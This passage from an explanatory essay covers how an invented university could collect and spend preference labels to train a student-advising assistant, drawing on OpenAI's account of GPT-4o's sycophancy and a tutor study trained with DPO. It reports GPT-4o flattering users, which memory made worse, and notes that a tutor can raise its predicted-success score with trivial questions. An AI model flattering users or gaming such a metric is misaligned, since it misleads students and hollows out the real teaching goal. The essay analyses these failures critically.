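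Users' ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says several changes that looked beneficial on their own may have contributed. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

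The week-nine student might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that promises her petition will succeed, weeks before she learns whether it will. Her vote would be sincere, so a test of attentiveness wouldn't screen it out. The university would do better to use ratings to find problems than to train on them directly. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so staff could read those conversations to find out what.

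### Measure results instead of taste

An assistant can also learn from what happens after a reply. The tutor in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, by Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025), learned from predictions of whether a student would answer the next question correctly. For each point in a set of mathematics dialogues, the researchers collected four possible tutor messages: one from the original human tutor and three from language models. A prediction model estimated the probability $y$ of a correct answer after each message. GPT-4o scored the message on a teaching rubric that covered accuracy, progress, hints, encouragement and whether the tutor avoided giving away the solution. With the rubric score $r$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined score was

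$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r,\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

If two messages' scores differed by more than 0.1, the better one became the chosen answer. This gave 9,662 training pairs for DPO without any labeling by annotators.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the criteria in its prompt | 0.43 | 7.20 |
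| Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| GPT-4o with the criteria in its prompt | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after imitation and DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

A small open model thus matched GPT-4o on the rubric and did much better on predicted correctness. The comparison favours the small model, though, because the same prediction model supplied its training signal and the final score. Given one case where the student answered correctly and one where she didn't, the prediction model also ranks them in the right order only 76% of the time. No real students took part at any stage, since GPT-3.5 played the students in the original dialogues.

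A student can also answer the next question correctly without learning anything. In one example, a student is working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o explains part of the calculation and asks for the total profit, and the predicted success rate is 0.59. The trained tutor asks what $50 divided by 2 is, and the predicted rate is 0.84. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor can also raise its score by asking questions that hardly anyone gets wrong. The rubric limits this only as far as GPT-4o detects it.

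Two university students compared the tutors in 50 situations. On average, they ranked the trained tutor as the most likely to lead to a correct answer and gave it 8.55 out of 10 on the rubric, against 8.07 for GPT-4o. But the two students' rankings barely correlated (0.06), so they were a weak check on the prediction model. Scarlatos and colleagues say a trial with real students has to come next.

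The university could measure real outcomes, such as whether a student who asks about withdrawal then files a complete petition. This would take a long time, because few students withdraw in any term, and it would mean linking conversations to student records. The university would also have to choose the outcome carefully, because counting petitions would reward an assistant that pushed students to file hopeless ones. It would be easier to show students a reply and then ask what they would have to do and by when. This tests whether they understood the reply, which a preference label doesn't.

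### The 3,000 labels, spent differently

The invented university can combine several of these methods and keep its budget if it divides the work by type of question:

| Task | Who does it | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Check the facts in 200 draft replies | The registrar and the adviser, both on every reply | 400 |
| Choose between replies to students in distress | Two counsellors, both on the same 150 pairs | 300 |
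| Choose between replies that differ in length or tone | 150 students and staff drawn at random, ten pairs each | 1,500 |
| Compare the finished assistant with an untrained one | 70 other students, ten pairs each | 700 |
| Check the facts in the finished assistant's replies | Two members of the petitions committee, 50 replies each | 100 |

Factual accuracy comes first. On difficult questions, Coyne would even allow a developer to exclude annotators who lack the relevant expertise. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, shows how to hold experts to a common standard. Annotators with legal knowledge first write a rubric of what a sound answer must contain. A program or a language model scores the candidate answers, and a person then checks each resulting pair against the rubric. The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which the person and the automatic score agree.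 The university should look closely at the pairs on which they disagree, since these may reveal an ambiguous regulation.

For the week-nine question, the registrar can use her written rule as the rubric. When a draft omits something the rule requires, she adds it, as the TAs in the probability course could, and the corrected reply becomes the chosen answer in a pair with the draft. Writing a correction takes longer than clicking on the better reply, and fifty corrections at ten minutes each would add about eight hours of work. Dates and success rates change every year, so the assistant should look them up in a document rather than memorise them.

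A language model then rewrites each of the 200 approved replies as three pairs. The two replies in a pair state the same facts and differ in only one respect, such as length, warmth or the amount of detail. Each of the 150 students and staff judges eight of the 600 pairs, so two people see every pair. Because the facts match, someone who picks the shorter reply can't be choosing it for its facts. Rewriting can still drop a condition by accident, so annotators need a button to report facts that don't match.

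Everyone also judges the same two extra pairs, which show how opinion is divided and stay out of the training data. For these pairs, the university could copy the format of *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models. Its annotators choose "A", "B" or "tie" separately for relevance, naturalness and truthfulness, and write a reason for each choice. Writing reasons for every pair would take too long, but 150 reasons for one pair would show whether students who reject the sympathetic reply find it patronising or just long.

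If people differ as much as the earlier example assumed, the variance formula gives a typical error of 0.017 for this group, compared with 0.087 for three people drawn at random. The smaller error depends on most of the people invited taking part. If only those with time to spare accept, they may also have more patience for long replies. Finding and reminding over 200 people also takes work that isn't included in the label count, although most of them would spend only 20 minutes.

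The 70 students in the final test have not labelled anything. They compare the trained assistant's replies with those of the same starting model given the university's written rules in its prompt, without knowing which model wrote which reply. If training doesn't beat the prompt, the university doesn't need to maintain a trained model. A win rate of 55% would be about two standard errors above an even split, so the test can detect a modest improvement but not a slight one. The university could also ask the students what each reply requires them to do.

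The petitions committee checks what students can't. If its two members find no errors in 100 replies, the true error rate is probably below 3%, since an assistant with a 3% error rate would get all 100 right only about 5% of the time. An error rate of 3% may still be too high for questions about visas.

### What the university still has to decide

No number of labels can determine whether the university should publish the success rate of petitions, or determine who counts as the community. A random draw from the full lists of students and staff would give each person an equal chance of being chosen, but the assistant writes to students, so the university might decide that staff should have no vote on tone.

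The university also has to decide what to do when opinion is divided. If 60% of the 150 people prefer short replies, DPO can turn that into short replies for almost everyone. The university could instead let each student choose. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, against the general trend. They consider formatting safe to personalise, unlike politics. Length is probably safe too, as long as short replies still include the deadline and the form.

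The university needs to decide before the test begins whether to invite more students from small groups. If 14 of the 70 students come from abroad, the standard error for them alone is almost six percentage points, so the assistant could serve them noticeably worse without anyone being able to tell. Inviting more of them means taking labels from elsewhere or increasing the budget.

Finally, someone needs the authority to stop the release. Students might prefer the trained assistant by a wide margin while a counsellor has doubts about it that she can't fully explain. OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-4o despite such doubts when it already had good results from users. The university should agree beforehand whose doubts are enough to stop a release.
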